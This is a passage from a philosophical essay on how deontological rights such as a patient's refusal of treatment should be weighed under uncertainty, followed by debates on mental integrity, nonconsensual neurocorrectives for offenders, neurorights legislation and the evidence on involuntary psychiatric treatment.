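Tarsney then assumes that breaking an absolute duty is worse than any ordinary outcome and that fulfilling one is better than any ordinary outcome. Suppose the unconscious man's life will score 80 if he has the transfusion and 0 if he dies. Under these assumptions, the possible results from worst to best are giving blood to a man who refused it, letting a man die who had not refused it (0), saving a man who had not refused it (80), and respecting a refusal. The table shows the chance of reaching each level or a better one.

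| Chance that he refused | Doctor's choice | 0 or better | 80 or better | Refusal respected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Leave him alone | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | Give the transfusion | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 8% | Leave him alone | 100% | 8% | 8% |
| 8% | Give the transfusion | 92% | 92% | 0% |

If the chance of a refusal is 50%, leaving him alone is at least as likely as the transfusion to reach any given score, and more likely to reach some scores, so it dominates. At 49%, the transfusion has a 51% chance of scoring 80 or better, compared with 49% for leaving him alone, and neither option dominates. The threshold is therefore exactly one half, so at 8% the principle does not forbid the transfusion.

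The result assumes that the doctor knows what the treatment will do, but the brain treatment from earlier has only an 80% chance of raising a patient's score to 90. If p is the chance that she refused, leaving her alone has a chance p of doing at least as well as 90, and treating her has a chance of 0.8(1 − p). These are equal when p is about 44%, so the uncertain benefit lowers the threshold from 50% to about 44%.

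Few defenders of rights will be happy with a threshold near one half. A doctor with a 49% chance of violating someone's refusal should surely not go ahead as if the refusal were unlikely. Tarsney admits that it would be equally implausible for a judge to ignore a 49% chance that a defendant is innocent, and that the threshold is the same for serious and trivial duties. He replies that dominance sets only a minimum level of caution, and that deontologists may have other reasons to be more cautious. So the argument shows that the doctor must hold back in some cases, but not that he may go ahead in the rest.

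The assumption that respecting a refusal is better than any ordinary outcome is also doubtful. It makes sense to call violating a refusal terrible, but leaving someone alone when he has asked for it seems like doing the minimum. If respecting a refusal scored no better than 0, leaving the man alone would have no chance of reaching 80, and it would dominate treatment only if he had certainly refused. On Tarsney's scale, a doctor who has let a man die should be more delighted to find the card afterward than he would have been to save someone who wanted to live, though relief would be more natural.

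To deal with risks that add up, Tarsney proposes that deontologists evaluate each choice separately and not score combinations of choices independently. The doctor could then treat all ten men, even by a single order, if he could have treated each separately. If he could only treat all or none, he would face one choice with a 57% chance of violating a right, and would have to let all ten die. Tarsney calls such results extremely counterintuitive but thinks that absolutists cannot avoid a drawback of about this size.

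He supports this with a series of cases that runs from a small risk to a certain violation. A hospital version could start with a thousand unconscious patients, each of whom has a 1% chance of having refused blood. The doctor is almost certain to wrong someone if he treats them all, but few people would tell him to let them all die. Suppose a clerk then finds ten refusal cards with the names torn off. Each patient's chance is still 1%, so it is hard to see why the doctor should stop. If the clerk finds the names too, the doctor can leave those ten alone and treat the other 990. But if he could only treat everyone or no one, he couldn't use the names, and it would be odd if learning them changed what he should do. An absolutist has to forbid treatment at some point in this series, and wherever he does, he will judge two very similar cases differently.

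### Weighing the right by its probability

In Lazar's *Duty and Doubt*, the strength of a constraint falls in proportion to the chance that it applies. Huemer recommends the same method to anyone willing to give the constraint a finite weight. If W is the weight of a refusal, p the chance that the patient refused and G the gain from treatment, the doctor may treat when

G > p × W.

Suppose that W, the weight of the constraint, is 500 points and that the treatment does the patient as much good whether or not he has refused it. If the chance of refusal is 8%, the constraint counts for 40 points. The brain treatment gains only 34, so the doctor may not give it. The transfusion gains 80, so he may give it, and he could do so up to a 16% chance of refusal. If no patient can gain more than 100 points, a refusal that the doctor is sure of always outweighs the patient's own benefit, so W need not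 be infinite. The doctor also gets the same answer whether he considers patients together or one at a time, because ten transfusions gain 800 points and the constraint counts for 400.

Lazar also objects to ignoring small chances, because the answer depends on how people divide them up. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) gives the example of two commanders who want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray. If Boris's missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 civilians in it. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, with 99 civilians in one and 101 in the other, and the chance of hitting each is 0.2%. If both commanders ignore chances below 0.3%, Boris may not fire but Doris may. A doctor who ignored chances below 10% could ignore a 16% chance of refusal in the same way, by listing religious refusals and refusals from fear separately at 8% each.

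Somebody has to choose the weight of 500, which is an obvious weakness. A doctor can work backward from a judgment he is surer of. If he thinks a life-saving transfusion becomes wrong at about a 16% chance of refusal, he has given refusals a weight of 500. This doesn't prove that the judgment is right, but it commits him to using the same weight for other treatments.

### Whether this is still expected value

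Lazar calculates expected value, and a utilitarian could do the same calculation, but the numbers would stand for different things. The utilitarian's figure for overriding a refusal covers things like fear and lost trust, so it shrinks when the treatment is secret and nobody suffers. Lazar's figure can stand for a duty that the doctor owes the patient, so it stays at 500 even if the patient never finds out. Lazar can therefore say that the doctor who secretly gave a successful treatment under anesthetic wronged the patient.

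A constraint can also give each person a special reason not to violate it herself. Under such a constraint, a psychiatrist who could stop three colleagues from injecting unwilling patients by injecting one unwilling patient herself would have to give more weight to her own violation than to theirs. A utilitarian would count all four violations equally. Lazar also denies that people must always do what has the highest expected value. Under one rule he offers, a person need not choose a better option if it would require too great a sacrifice. A doctor would not have to drive through a flood to look for the missing card, though he might have to make a phone call.

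Tarsney says that this kind of approach gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology, because a large enough benefit to other people can always justify a violation. Lazar and Lee-Stronach have suggested elsewhere that the total value of benefits might have a ceiling. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives can never be worth more than 100, and killing an innocent person counts for −1,000. No number of lives could then justify a certain killing, but a large enough number could justify a risk of up to 10%. However, once the total is near the ceiling, saving many more lives adds almost no value.

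Others reject the multiplication itself, as Tenenbaum does in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*. One reason is that taking a risk with someone's rights may wrong him even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the doctor cannot be bothered to look for the card, gives the transfusion, and later learns that the man had never refused. In an ordinary calculation, this outcome is just as good as if the doctor had known all along. But the man might fairly complain that the doctor did not care what he wanted. In reply, Lazar thinks that breaching a duty is worse the likelier the breach seemed beforehand, because it shows more disrespect, and he counts this in the weight of the breach without changing the probabilities. That explains why some violations are worse than others, but this man had never refused, so no refusal was violated. Lazar would need a separate duty not to be careless about refusals.

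Tarsney's objection is not very damaging for people who think a large enough good can override a right, and Lazar's approach gives them a sensible way to handle doubt. Lazar's approach is less useful to someone who thinks that no number of gains to other people could ever justify violating a right. That person has to accept either a ceiling on benefits or one of the awkward thresholds.

### When leaving the patient alone may also wrong him

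All these answers treat leaving the patient alone as the safe choice, but a man who wanted to live may have a claim on the doctor's help, and there is a 92% chance that he never refused it. Lee-Stronach proves that a rule that judges each act only by its own risk cannot do all four of these things: give an answer in every case, allow some risks, forbid others that fall short of certainty, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. His proof does not cover rules that compare an act with the alternatives. The doctor could use such a rule by asking which option carries the lesser risk of wronging the man.

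In *Experts, Rights and Precaution*, Bielby and Ward (2012) apply a principle they call rights precautionism to mental health decisions. They accept that patients have a right against interference and a right to help with their health, and that these rights can conflict within one person. Under this principle, the decision-maker should consider how important each right is, how strong the evidence is that a given choice would violate it, and how bad a mistake in each direction would be. The patient, or someone speaking for her, must have a fair chance to challenge the assessment.

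The precautionary principle can favor either intervening or leaving a person alone. Bielby and Ward describe a patient who doctors believe is in a permanent vegetative state. If the doctors are wrong, withdrawing food could violate his right to life, so they should normally keep feeding him. But if they are right, and he gave an advance instruction to stop feeding him in that condition, continuing violates his right to decide.

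Bielby and Ward's main example is Emma, a woman with severe depression who refuses electroconvulsive therapy. Her doctors judge that she lacks capacity and give it to her against her will. A later assessment finds that she had made a competent decision. She eventually recovers with another drug, but the experience leaves her distrustful of psychiatrists and delays her recovery. Bielby and Ward think that wrongly finding that she lacked capacity and wrongly finding that she had it were about equally serious mistakes, so it was reasonable to ask whether she more likely than not lacked capacity. If the assessors investigated properly and reasonably believed that she lacked capacity, they infringed her rights but did not violate them.

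They would allow exceptions in both directions. If Emma probably lacks capacity but the treatment is little better than the alternatives, doctors might still have to respect her refusal. If she may well have capacity but her outlook without treatment is extremely bleak, assessors might be justified in finding that she lacks it. The second exception is hard to reconcile with a right to refuse, because it lets assessors reach a better result by recording a finding that the evidence doesn't support. It would be more honest to say, as Fogal and Schwan do, that doctors are overriding a partly autonomous choice.

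Bielby and Ward themselves see a danger in discretion, because people who make decisions about mental health face much more pressure to prevent a patient from hurting someone than to avoid an unnecessary detention. They therefore prefer a fixed standard of proof where weighing each case would often lead to unjustified decisions. Criminal courts work this way, so a judge may not convict a suspected serial killer on weaker evidence just because he would be dangerous if he were guilty.

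They also deny that any formula can determine how large a risk to one right outweighs a given risk to another, so they would find Lazar's 500 too precise. But the judgment in the missing-card case is not very close. The man has probably not refused blood. Wrongly transfusing him and wrongly letting him die would both be serious wrongs, but only the transfusion could be stopped partway or followed by an apology to him. The doctor should give the blood and have someone keep looking for the card. If it turns up during the transfusion, the doctor should stop.

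### Doubt about moral principles

So far the doctor has been unsure of a fact, namely whether the man refused. Now suppose he finds the card and learns that the man signed it the day after an operation, while taking strong painkillers. The doctor knows how strong the drugs were and what the man said, but he is unsure whether a refusal made in that state is binding. Tarsney gives a similar example, about a promise that someone made from a hospital bed and later forgot. His argument from dominance applies equally to both kinds of doubt, so a doctor who thought it at least 50% likely that the refusal was binding would have to respect it.

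In the 17th century, the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement, held that people should avoid any act with even a small chance of being wrong. Other Catholic theologians accepted probabiliorism, the view that a person may take a moral risk only if the act is more likely to be right than wrong. This standard is close to Tarsney's threshold of one half.

Treating the two kinds of doubt alike leads to trouble when the doubt is about whether a constraint exists. Pruss (2022), in *another thought on consequentializing*, imagines a constraint so strong that nobody may violate it even to save a million lives. Suppose someone can do an act that will save ten thousand people, but she thinks there is a 1% chance that such a constraint forbids it. If violating the constraint counts as worse than a million deaths, then a 1% chance of violating it is worse than ten thousand deaths, so she must let them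 die. Pruss thinks this is surely wrong.

The same arithmetic can also weaken a patient's right. Suppose a woman clearly refuses a transfusion that would gain her 80 points, and her doctor thinks there is only a 10% chance that refusals are binding. If overriding a binding refusal counts as a loss of 500 points, her refusal counts for only 50, and he may treat her. A doctor confident enough that refusals are binding would have to respect hers. It is reasonable for her protection to depend on whether anyone can find the card recording her refusal, but not on how strongly her doctor believes in rights.

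Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that moral doubts affect what people ought to do in the way that doubts about facts do. On that view, a doctor who doubts the right to refuse after reading Bentham is not excused by that doubt for overriding a refusal. Field (2019) disagrees in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, using cases like that of Jill and her three drugs to explain away the apparent differences between the two kinds of doubt. Even if Field is right, a hospital has good reason not to leave the matter to each doctor's conscience. It can require all doctors to honor a clear refusal and let them judge whether the patient gave one.

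## Whether changing a mind is worse than touching or confining a body

If a doctor using Lazar's method assigns every refusal a weight of 500 points, he may give the brain treatment, which gains a patient 34 points, as long as the chance that she has refused it is below 6.8%. Many people would want him to give a refusal more weight when the treatment would change how the patient thinks and feels. Doubling the weight would lower the limit to 3.4%.

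Philosophers have debated whether the mind deserves more protection than the body mainly in the case of criminals, because states already lock criminals up without their consent. If changing a mind is no worse than imprisonment, forced treatment is harder to object to, at least for people who have lost some of their rights by committing crimes.

### From confinement to injection

Neurocorrectives are neurointerventions, such as libido-suppressing drugs, that aim to make offenders less likely to reoffend. Many writers have assumed that they require the offender's consent, because without it an injection would infringe his right to bodily integrity, which protects people against significant interference with their bodies. In *Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives and Bodily Integrity*, Douglas defends his 2014 challenge to this assumption.

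He starts from a mild kind of prison, which he calls minimal incarceration. Inmates cannot go where they like or see whom they like, but they are as safe as people outside, and they can still study, consult a lawyer and take part in politics. His argument runs:

1. The state may sometimes hold a serious offender in minimal incarceration without his consent.
2. It may not do this to a similar person who has committed no crime, so the offender's crime must have weakened his rights to move freely and to associate with others.
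3. A crime that weakens those rights might also weaken his right against an injection.
4. Anyone who denies this has to explain why it would take a more serious crime to weaken the right against an injection.
5. The most promising explanations fail.
6. So if minimal incarceration is permissible, the bodily interference in an injection does not make a nonconsensual neurocorrective impermissible.

Douglas limits his conclusion. He is not sure that even minimal incarceration is permissible, and he allows that a neurocorrective might be wrong because of what it does to the mind.

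The argument depends mostly on step 5. One possible explanation is that people find forced injections worse than confinement, and Douglas tests this with a pair of cases. Jill has a new strain of Ebola that could kill many people, and the only way to stop it from spreading is to quarantine her for three months. Jane also has such a virus, but the only way to keep her from infecting others is to inject her with a drug that won't cure her. Both women refuse. If the right against an injection were generally stronger, the virus would have to threaten more people to justify injecting Jane than to justify quarantining Jill. Douglas does not find it clear that it would.

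Elizabeth Shaw, a legal scholar, objects that an epidemic is an emergency and most decisions about offenders are not. Douglas answers that if judgments about emergencies do not apply to prisons, they cannot support her side either. He also mentions people the police catch in the last stages of planning a massacre, who are as urgent a danger as Jane. These replies defend a modest claim well, but Douglas admits he has no clear intuition that the thresholds are equal, so the epidemic example gives his view little positive support.

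Shaw adds that the state can usually choose between confining an offender and drugging him, whereas only one measure would work on each of the women. Douglas thinks cases with both options are harder to interpret, because it would seem best to let the person choose. Our preference for giving people a choice would then hide which right we thought was stronger.

### Anne, Joe and the sleeper

Shaw offers two cases in which confinement does seem better than interfering with the body. Eleven-year-old Anne keeps taking serious risks, and her parents expect that either grounding her or hitting her would stop her. Joe lives in a remote cottage and has a condition that makes him black out at the wheel. The authorities could forbid him to drive, or they could forcibly inject him with a drug that would keep him conscious on the road without treating his illness. Shaw thinks Anne's parents should ground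 her and the authorities should stop Joe from driving.

Douglas agrees about both cases but explains them differently. Hitting a child inflicts pain on purpose, which an injection need not do. Banning a man from driving does not confine him. Joe's brother John cannot afford a roadworthy car, and the state does not seem to violate John's freedom of movement by keeping his dangerous car off the road. Locking Joe in his cottage for years would be a closer comparison. Many people who would take away Joe's car might prefer the injection to locking him up, and Joe might too.

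Shaw also cites a study of Swiss psychiatric patients hospitalized in 1981, who tended to prefer seclusion or physical restraint to forced medication. The much larger European study by McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe similarly linked lower approval to forced medication but not to seclusion or restraint. Douglas replies that drugs had worse side effects in 1981, and that seclusion takes little freedom from someone already on a locked ward. He also suggests that the patients may have objected more to the drugs' effects on their minds than to the injection. If so, the evidence supports a right over the mind rather than a stronger right over the body.

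He makes a similar point with an imagined treatment. Suppose a weak current from electrodes on the scalp could suppress violent impulses. The current enters the head, but so does light when someone switches on a lamp to wake a sleeper, and hardly anyone thinks this infringes the sleeper's right to bodily integrity. If it would still be wrong to use the current on a man who refuses it, the reason must be what it does to his mind.

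Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Neurointerventions in Criminal Justice*, partly resist this conclusion. They think implanting electrodes in a man's brain without his consent would severely infringe his right to bodily integrity, but that the stimulation afterward may change only a little chemistry in some cells. They suggest judging how severe an infringement is partly by how much it disrupts a person's functioning. For example, squeezing someone's throat is worse than touching it. On that view, a small change to the brain can be a serious bodily infringement because of its effects on thought and behavior, so the right over the body already provides some of the protection that a right over the mind would.

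Gulzaar Barn, another critic, turns Douglas's argument against prisons. She imagines a punishment that simulates an offender's own crime being committed against him and makes it seem to last longer, and a drug that puts a released offender to sleep from six in the evening to six in the morning to keep him away from gangs. If prison makes these permissible, she argues, we should give up prison. Douglas agrees that such an implication would probably be decisive, but he denies that it follows, because the simulation inflicts suffering and the drug stops the man from acting at all, and a neurocorrective need not do either. He can say this only because he counts some interference with the mind as worse than confinement, so he also needs an account of which kinds are.

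### The barista and the housemate

Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, compare two well-meaning baristas. One thinks a regular customer looks wheezy and secretly puts a mild asthma drug in his coffee, so that he breathes more easily for a few hours. The other thinks her customer looks sad and secretly gives him a mild, fast-acting antidepressant. Both drugs enter the body in the same way, are equally mild and do some good. Douglas and Forsberg think giving the antidepressant is the more serious wrong, or at least a different one, and suggest that it breaks an additional duty not to interfere with other people's minds.

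In another of their cases, a neuroscience student notices that her housemate's leg is sore after a half-marathon. She creeps into the housemate's room and holds magnets just above the housemate's scalp, which reduces the pain for several days. She touches nobody and does no damage. Her act still seems wrong, and a right over the body does not easily explain why.

Douglas and Forsberg add that the usual grounds for rights over the body also support rights over the mind. If people own themselves, or have authority over themselves like a state's authority over its territory, their minds are at least as much a part of them as their bodies are. They are unsure, though, whether the law should recognize such a right. Douglas goes further in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (2024). He argues that five other explanations of why acts like these are wrong each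 leave part of the wrong unexplained, and concludes that people have a moral right against mental interference.

### What mental integrity might be

Mental integrity is the protected condition of being free from certain kinds of nonconsensual interference with one's mind. Definitions differ over which kinds count, and the broadest definitions appeal to control. The philosopher Andrea Lavazza, for example, called mental integrity "the individual's mastery of his mental states". In *The Mystery of Mental Integrity*, Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues (2023) object that nobody has such mastery, because thoughts mostly arrive without our choosing them, and to choose a thought we would need to know what it was before we had it.

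In 2017, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a much narrower definition, under which an act threatens mental integrity only if it directly manipulates the brain's signals, lacks the person's informed consent and causes physical or psychological harm. Ligthart (2025), in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, points out that this would exclude secretly using an electric current to make another person happier or kinder. It would also exclude the case of the helpful housemate. Harm is also too broad a test, because a parent who sincerely tells a child that he is a disappointment may hurt him badly without violating any of his rights.

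Ligthart prefers to define the right as protection against significant mental interference, drawing on Douglas and Forsberg for the idea of a threshold. A tiny effect on someone's mood would not infringe a right over the mind, just as waving a hand near someone's arm so that the hairs quiver does not infringe a right over the body. Elsewhere, Douglas suggests judging significance by how many mental states change, how central they are to the person, and how large and lasting the change is.

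Critics may object that such a right would cover nearly everything that matters in human relations, such as love affairs and bad news. Ligthart gives three answers. Human rights mainly bind states, so friends who upset each other do not usually infringe them. People often consent to being influenced, as they do when they open a newspaper. And the state may justifiably infringe most rights, so a right can cover many acts without forbidding them all. For example, the European Court of Human Rights treats even a cheek swab taken without consent as an interference with private life, but it can accept this if the reasons are good enough.

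On Zohny and colleagues' definition, a neurotechnology threatens mental integrity when it bypasses a person's reasoning in a way that reliably alienates her from her own mental states, so that they seem foreign or distressingly separate from her. Some patients with deep brain stimulation describe something like this. The definition applies even if the person consents. A patient with Parkinson's disease may reasonably accept some alienation in return for being able to move, but the alienation is still a loss.

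The definition fits those patients well but does not cover the most successful kinds of mind control. If a doctor secretly treated the melancholy painter and she became calm, sociable and pleased with herself, she would not feel alienated, even though she would have found her new self foreign before the treatment.

Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, would give the painter a different protection. He limits the right to mental integrity to protection against nonconsensual interference that bypasses reasoning and causes mental harm. If the interference is significant but harmless, it violates a separate right, cognitive liberty, the right to control one's own brain and mind. This right also includes the freedom to change one's own mental states, for instance with a drug or a device. Cassinadri imagines a chemist whose perfume makes everyone fall in love with him. His victims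 may be happy, but he has violated their cognitive liberty. This reserves "integrity" for cases of damage, although someone who finds the happy victims' situation more disturbing than a harmful one may wonder why it comes under a different right.

### Persuasion, school, medication and prison

All but the broadest of these definitions need a way to tell interference from ordinary influence. Philosophers have proposed drawing the line by the route an influence takes into the brain, by whether it bypasses the person's reasoning, or by whether someone intends to change her mind. Most people accept persuasion, schooling and some kind of prison, but they disagree about forced medication. Only the route into the brain divides the examples in the same way:

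| | Reaches the brain other than through the senses | Bypasses reasoning | Aims to change the mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving someone an argument | No | No | Yes |
| Teaching a small child manners | No | Largely | Yes |
| Forcibly giving an antipsychotic drug | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Imprisoning someone | No | Partly | Sometimes |

The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel defend the distinction between direct and indirect influence. An indirect influence reaches a person through her senses, so she can notice it, think about it and argue back. A direct influence, such as a drug or an electric current, bypasses the senses, and she usually has much less control over its effects.

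However, whether an influence reaches the mind through the senses or directly through the brain is only a rough guide to how much control the person keeps. Subliminal images enter through the eyes, but the viewer does not notice them and so cannot question them. In an experiment that Zohny and colleagues describe, three people played a game like Tetris through linked brains. Two sent signals that made the third see a flash of light, which indicated whether to turn a falling block. The signals, some of them false, bypassed his eyes, but he could still decide whether to trust them. The European Court of Human Rights has also found that defamation and threats can infringe a person's psychological integrity, and Ligthart thinks that restricting the right to direct influences on the brain would remove protection that people already have.

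The more important question seems to be whether an influence lets a person use her judgment. Zohny and colleagues illustrate this with three ways of coming to believe that the Earth is flat. Someone might argue for it aloud, send the same words directly to the hearing part of a person's brain, or stimulate her brain so that she simply believes it. Only the last gives her no chance to assess the idea.

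The distinction between engaging a person's reasoning and bypassing it works well for persuasion and subliminal images, but it is harder to apply to children and prisoners. A four-year-old learns to say thank you mostly by imitation and praise, long before he can judge the reasons for it. A man who leaves prison fearful and withdrawn usually did not become so by reasoning. Forcing an antipsychotic drug on a woman entering mania bypasses her reasoning, but if the drug works, she will be able to reason better a week later. Those who object to bypassing because it deprives people of their judgment have to count this in the drug's favor, while those who object to it as an intrusion do not.

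The bioethicists David Birks and Alena Buyx use intention to distinguish mandatory neurointerventions from prison. Prison may damage a person's mind as much as a drug would, but the court foresees this damage and does not intend it. Vallentyne, in *Neurointerventions*, summarizes their view as holding that mandatory neurointerventions are wrong in one respect because they intentionally interfere with mental states that are not themselves bad, though other considerations may outweigh this.

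Teachers and debaters also intend to change minds, so intention can matter only when the means are objectionable as well. Prison sentences may be intended to change minds too. A judge who wants a sentence to deter a burglar from stealing again wants to make him afraid, and one who wants to reform him wants to change his values. Ligthart adds that libido-suppressing drugs can cause depression, anxiety and lethargy as unintended side effects. If the right covered only intended changes, it would not protect people from some of these drugs' worst effects.

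Ligthart uses these features to decide how strong a justification must be. A significant change to someone's mind infringes the right however it comes about, but the infringement is more severe, and needs stronger reasons, if it leaves the person little control or causes psychological harm. He is less sure that intention matters in the same way. His approach seems the most sensible, because control and harm plainly come in degrees. It means that forced medication is harder to justify than a compulsory anger management course, but not that it is always harder to justify than years in a cell.

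### Whether autonomy is enough

Some bioethicists doubt that law or ethics needs the concept of mental integrity. In *Neurorights in question*, Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024) argue that supporters should either define the right more strictly or stop calling for a new one, because under loose definitions violations are everywhere.

Blumenthal‐Barby and Ubel also think the concept is superfluous, because familiar ideas such as autonomy, manipulation, privacy, harm and rights over the body already explain what is wrong in most of the cases. For example, the barista deceives her customer about why he feels cheerful, and a company that uses subliminal advertising manipulates its viewers.

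The case of the housemate with the magnets is harder to explain this way, because she causes no harm and is not trying to influence anyone's choices. Respect for autonomy, the seemingly obvious explanation, faces the same problem here as in the case of the surgeon and his anesthetized patient. Anyone who thinks the surgeon wronged the patient because her body was not his to use has good reason to say something similar about a mind.

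Zohny and colleagues also think that a person can lose autonomy without losing mental integrity, and vice versa. A patient whose doctor misleads her about a treatment loses some autonomy, but her mental integrity may remain intact. Someone who accepts a brain implant that makes some of her feelings seem foreign may gain autonomy overall, because she can walk and work again.

Aas, in *In defence of mental integrity*, answers Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel by comparing the mind with bodies, territories and stores of data, each of which stays integrated only if its boundary holds. He argues that a right to mental integrity is not redundant, because the mind's boundary differs from those of the body, the self and a person's life. He also denies that everyone who crosses it without consent commits a trespass, so people could still persuade and upset each other. Aas accepts that the right faces many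 difficulties. The hardest is probably saying where the boundary lies, because people's minds are made partly of what others have taught them.

### Whether forced treatment is an insult

Shaw has another objection, which does not depend on how strong an offender's rights are. She thinks that forcing a neurocorrective on an offender always expresses disrespect, because it conveys that he is fundamentally inferior and that the state must remake him. She argues that even flogging deals with him as he is, by giving him a reason not to offend again.

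De Marco and Douglas (2021) reply in *The Expressivist Objection to Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives*, assuming that a disrespectful act expresses something both negative and false about a person. Suppose a court orders a drug for a man with several convictions for the same serious crime, after psychological testing and several failed programs. The order may convey that he cannot control one kind of impulse, but if that is true, it does not misrepresent him. It also need not convey that he has no right to a hearing, because he can have a trial and appeals, and can help choose the drug and the dose.

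The order might instead convey that his rights over his mind and body are now weak enough for the state to override them. De Marco and Douglas argue that if his rights really are that weak, the message is true and does not insult him. If his rights are stronger, they argue, the message is false, but the treatment is already wrong because it violates them, and the insult adds nothing to the case against it.

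Shaw could say that drugging offenders has come to be insulting because of its history, which includes states castrating them. De Marco and Douglas point out that prisons have a similar history, including pillories and leg irons, yet few people conclude that every prison sentence implies the inmate has no rights at all. Shaw also compares forced treatment to harassment. Sending ten unwanted gifts to one person is worse than sending one each to ten people, and monthly injections might likewise become insulting through repetition. De Marco and Douglas think their dilemma applies to the whole series as much as to a single injection.

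The dilemma is a good answer to Shaw's definition of disrespect, but people can also feel humiliated by the truth. A man who knows that he cannot control himself may still find it degrading that a nurse comes every month to correct him. De Marco and Douglas admit that a different account of disrespect would escape the dilemma, but reply that it would give the state only some reason not to intervene. Compulsory talking therapy also implies that something is wrong with a man's judgment, and few people think this makes the therapy impermissible.

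### Whether it must at least do him good

Someone who accepts nonconsensual neurocorrectives in principle may still worry that states would misuse them. Dore-Horgan responds to this danger by requiring that they benefit the person treated, and argues that the usual safeguards are too weak without this requirement.

One such safeguard is proportionality, which limits the harm to what the crime or the danger warrants. But the most likely candidates for forced treatment are violent and sexual offenders, whom the public fears and despises, and judges and clinicians tend to overestimate how dangerous they are. Another safeguard allows only the least harmful measure that works. Dore-Horgan objects that the alternative is usually prison, where inmates face assault, overcrowding and poor mental health care, so almost any drug may look humane by comparison.

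Suppose a violent man's life would score 20 in prison, 30 if he went free on a drug that left him apathetic, and 40 if he went free without it. A rule that demands the least harmful effective measure would permit the drug, because 30 is better than 20. Dore-Horgan would forbid it, because it would leave him worse off than going free without it. She refuses to use prison as the baseline, since that would let one abuse justify another.

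Under her rule, this man may stay in prison at 20 when he could have lived outside at 30. He might ask for the drug, but if release depends on taking it, his agreement may not be valid consent. The rule is therefore best understood as protecting offenders in general, though some would have been better off without it. Dore‐Horgan accepts a similar disadvantage for the public, since the state would have to give up drugs that prevent crime merely by making people apathetic.

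She argues that it is not enough for the state to promise to do no harm, because treating someone without consent is itself a harm, and the treatment must bring some benefit to make up for it. English mental health guidance already expects doctors to use compulsory treatment in the community only when there is reasonable evidence that it will benefit the patient. She answers the charge of paternalism by saying that the main purpose is still to protect other people. Benefit is therefore a condition on the treatment and not the reason for it, and she does not claim that a good chance of benefit alone would justify treating someone who threatens nobody.

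### Brain surgery in a state hospital

A Michigan court faced many of these questions in 1973, in *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health*. The state had held a man, known in court as John Doe, for about seventeen years under a law on sexual psychopaths. Doctors in Detroit wanted to compare how well a drug and surgery to destroy a small part of the brain controlled aggression. Doe signed a consent form, his parents agreed, and two review committees approved. Gabe Kaimowitz, a legal aid lawyer, heard about the plan and sued before anyone operated.

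The court ruled that a person whom the state has detained against his will cannot validly consent to experimental brain surgery of this kind. The judges thought that long confinement had reduced such patients' ability to decide, and that nobody knew enough about the operation to inform them properly. They also thought the patients' agreement could not be voluntary, because the patients depended on the hospital for everything and might hope to earn their release by cooperating. The court also found that the operation threatened the freedom to form ideas, which it thought the constitutional protection of speech depends on.

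The judges also held Doe's detention unlawful, and once he was free he no longer wanted the surgery. His change of mind is strong evidence that confinement had shaped his consent, though it comes from one man. The ruling restricted detained people's choices only for experimental surgery, and the judges left open that such patients might one day consent to an established procedure. They had good reason to be strict, because the operation was irreversible and its benefits were very uncertain. Their reasoning is harder to extend to a drug that a prisoner can stop taking. Douglas's idea of letting an offender choose between confinement and treatment would also be useless if no detained person could choose freely.

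### Laws on neural rights

Lawmakers have recently returned to the subject because of devices that read or stimulate the brain. *Neurorights*, a study of law reform in Brazil and elsewhere in the global south, gives the most influential list of what new laws might protect: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity, which concerns a person's identity over time. It warns against treating the list as complete.

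In 2021, Chile amended its constitution to require the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets for recording brain signals, to delete the data it held on a former senator. In the United States, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These state laws restrict what companies may do with recordings from the brain or nervous system.

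UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and to insist on consent. It also advises against using neurotechnology on children for anything but treatment, and warns about employers using it to monitor their staff.

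International law gives some protection against altering people's minds. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the UN disability convention both refer to mental integrity, and the European Court of Human Rights treats it as part of private life. But Ligthart notes that courts have decided few cases about it and have not said how serious an interference must be to count. The American privacy laws do not address altering minds. A California court that orders a sex offender to take a libido-suppressing drug has to consider the constitution and the criminal law, but the state's protection of neural data gives the offender no ground for refusing.

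## How well the benefits of involuntary treatment can be predicted

The argument from expected value needs an estimate of how much good a treatment will do, and an error in that estimate can reverse the conclusion, as it did for the doctor who overrated the brain treatment's chance of success. Doctors take many of their estimates from drug trials, but people who join a trial have agreed to take the drug, so trials are a weak guide to what happens when nurses inject a patient who refuses. The drug may work just as well on her while she is taking it, but she may stop taking it the day she goes home, lose her job because she was absent for a week, or avoid doctors for years. An estimate of the benefit of forcing her has to include these effects, so it has to come from patients who were treated against their will.

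### Why simple comparisons mislead

Nearly a third of people treated for a first episode of psychosis or mania enter treatment involuntarily. According to Psychiatric News' *Patients Treated Involuntarily Following Onset of Psychosis or Mania Have Lower Functioning* (2026), these patients are doing less well five years later than those treated voluntarily. Involuntary treatment may have harmed them, or doctors may have used it on the people who were already the most ill.

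Comparing the outcomes of admitted and released patients can be misleading. Suppose 200 people arrive at a hospital in crisis. Half are severely ill, and each of them has a 10% chance of attempting suicide within a year if released and a 6% chance if hospitalized. The other half are mildly ill, and their chances are 2% if released and 1% if hospitalized. If doctors admit 90 of the severely ill people and 10 of the mildly ill ones, about 5.5% of the admitted patients will attempt suicide, compared with 2.8% of the released ones. Hospitalization will seem to double the risk, even though it lowers the risk for both groups.

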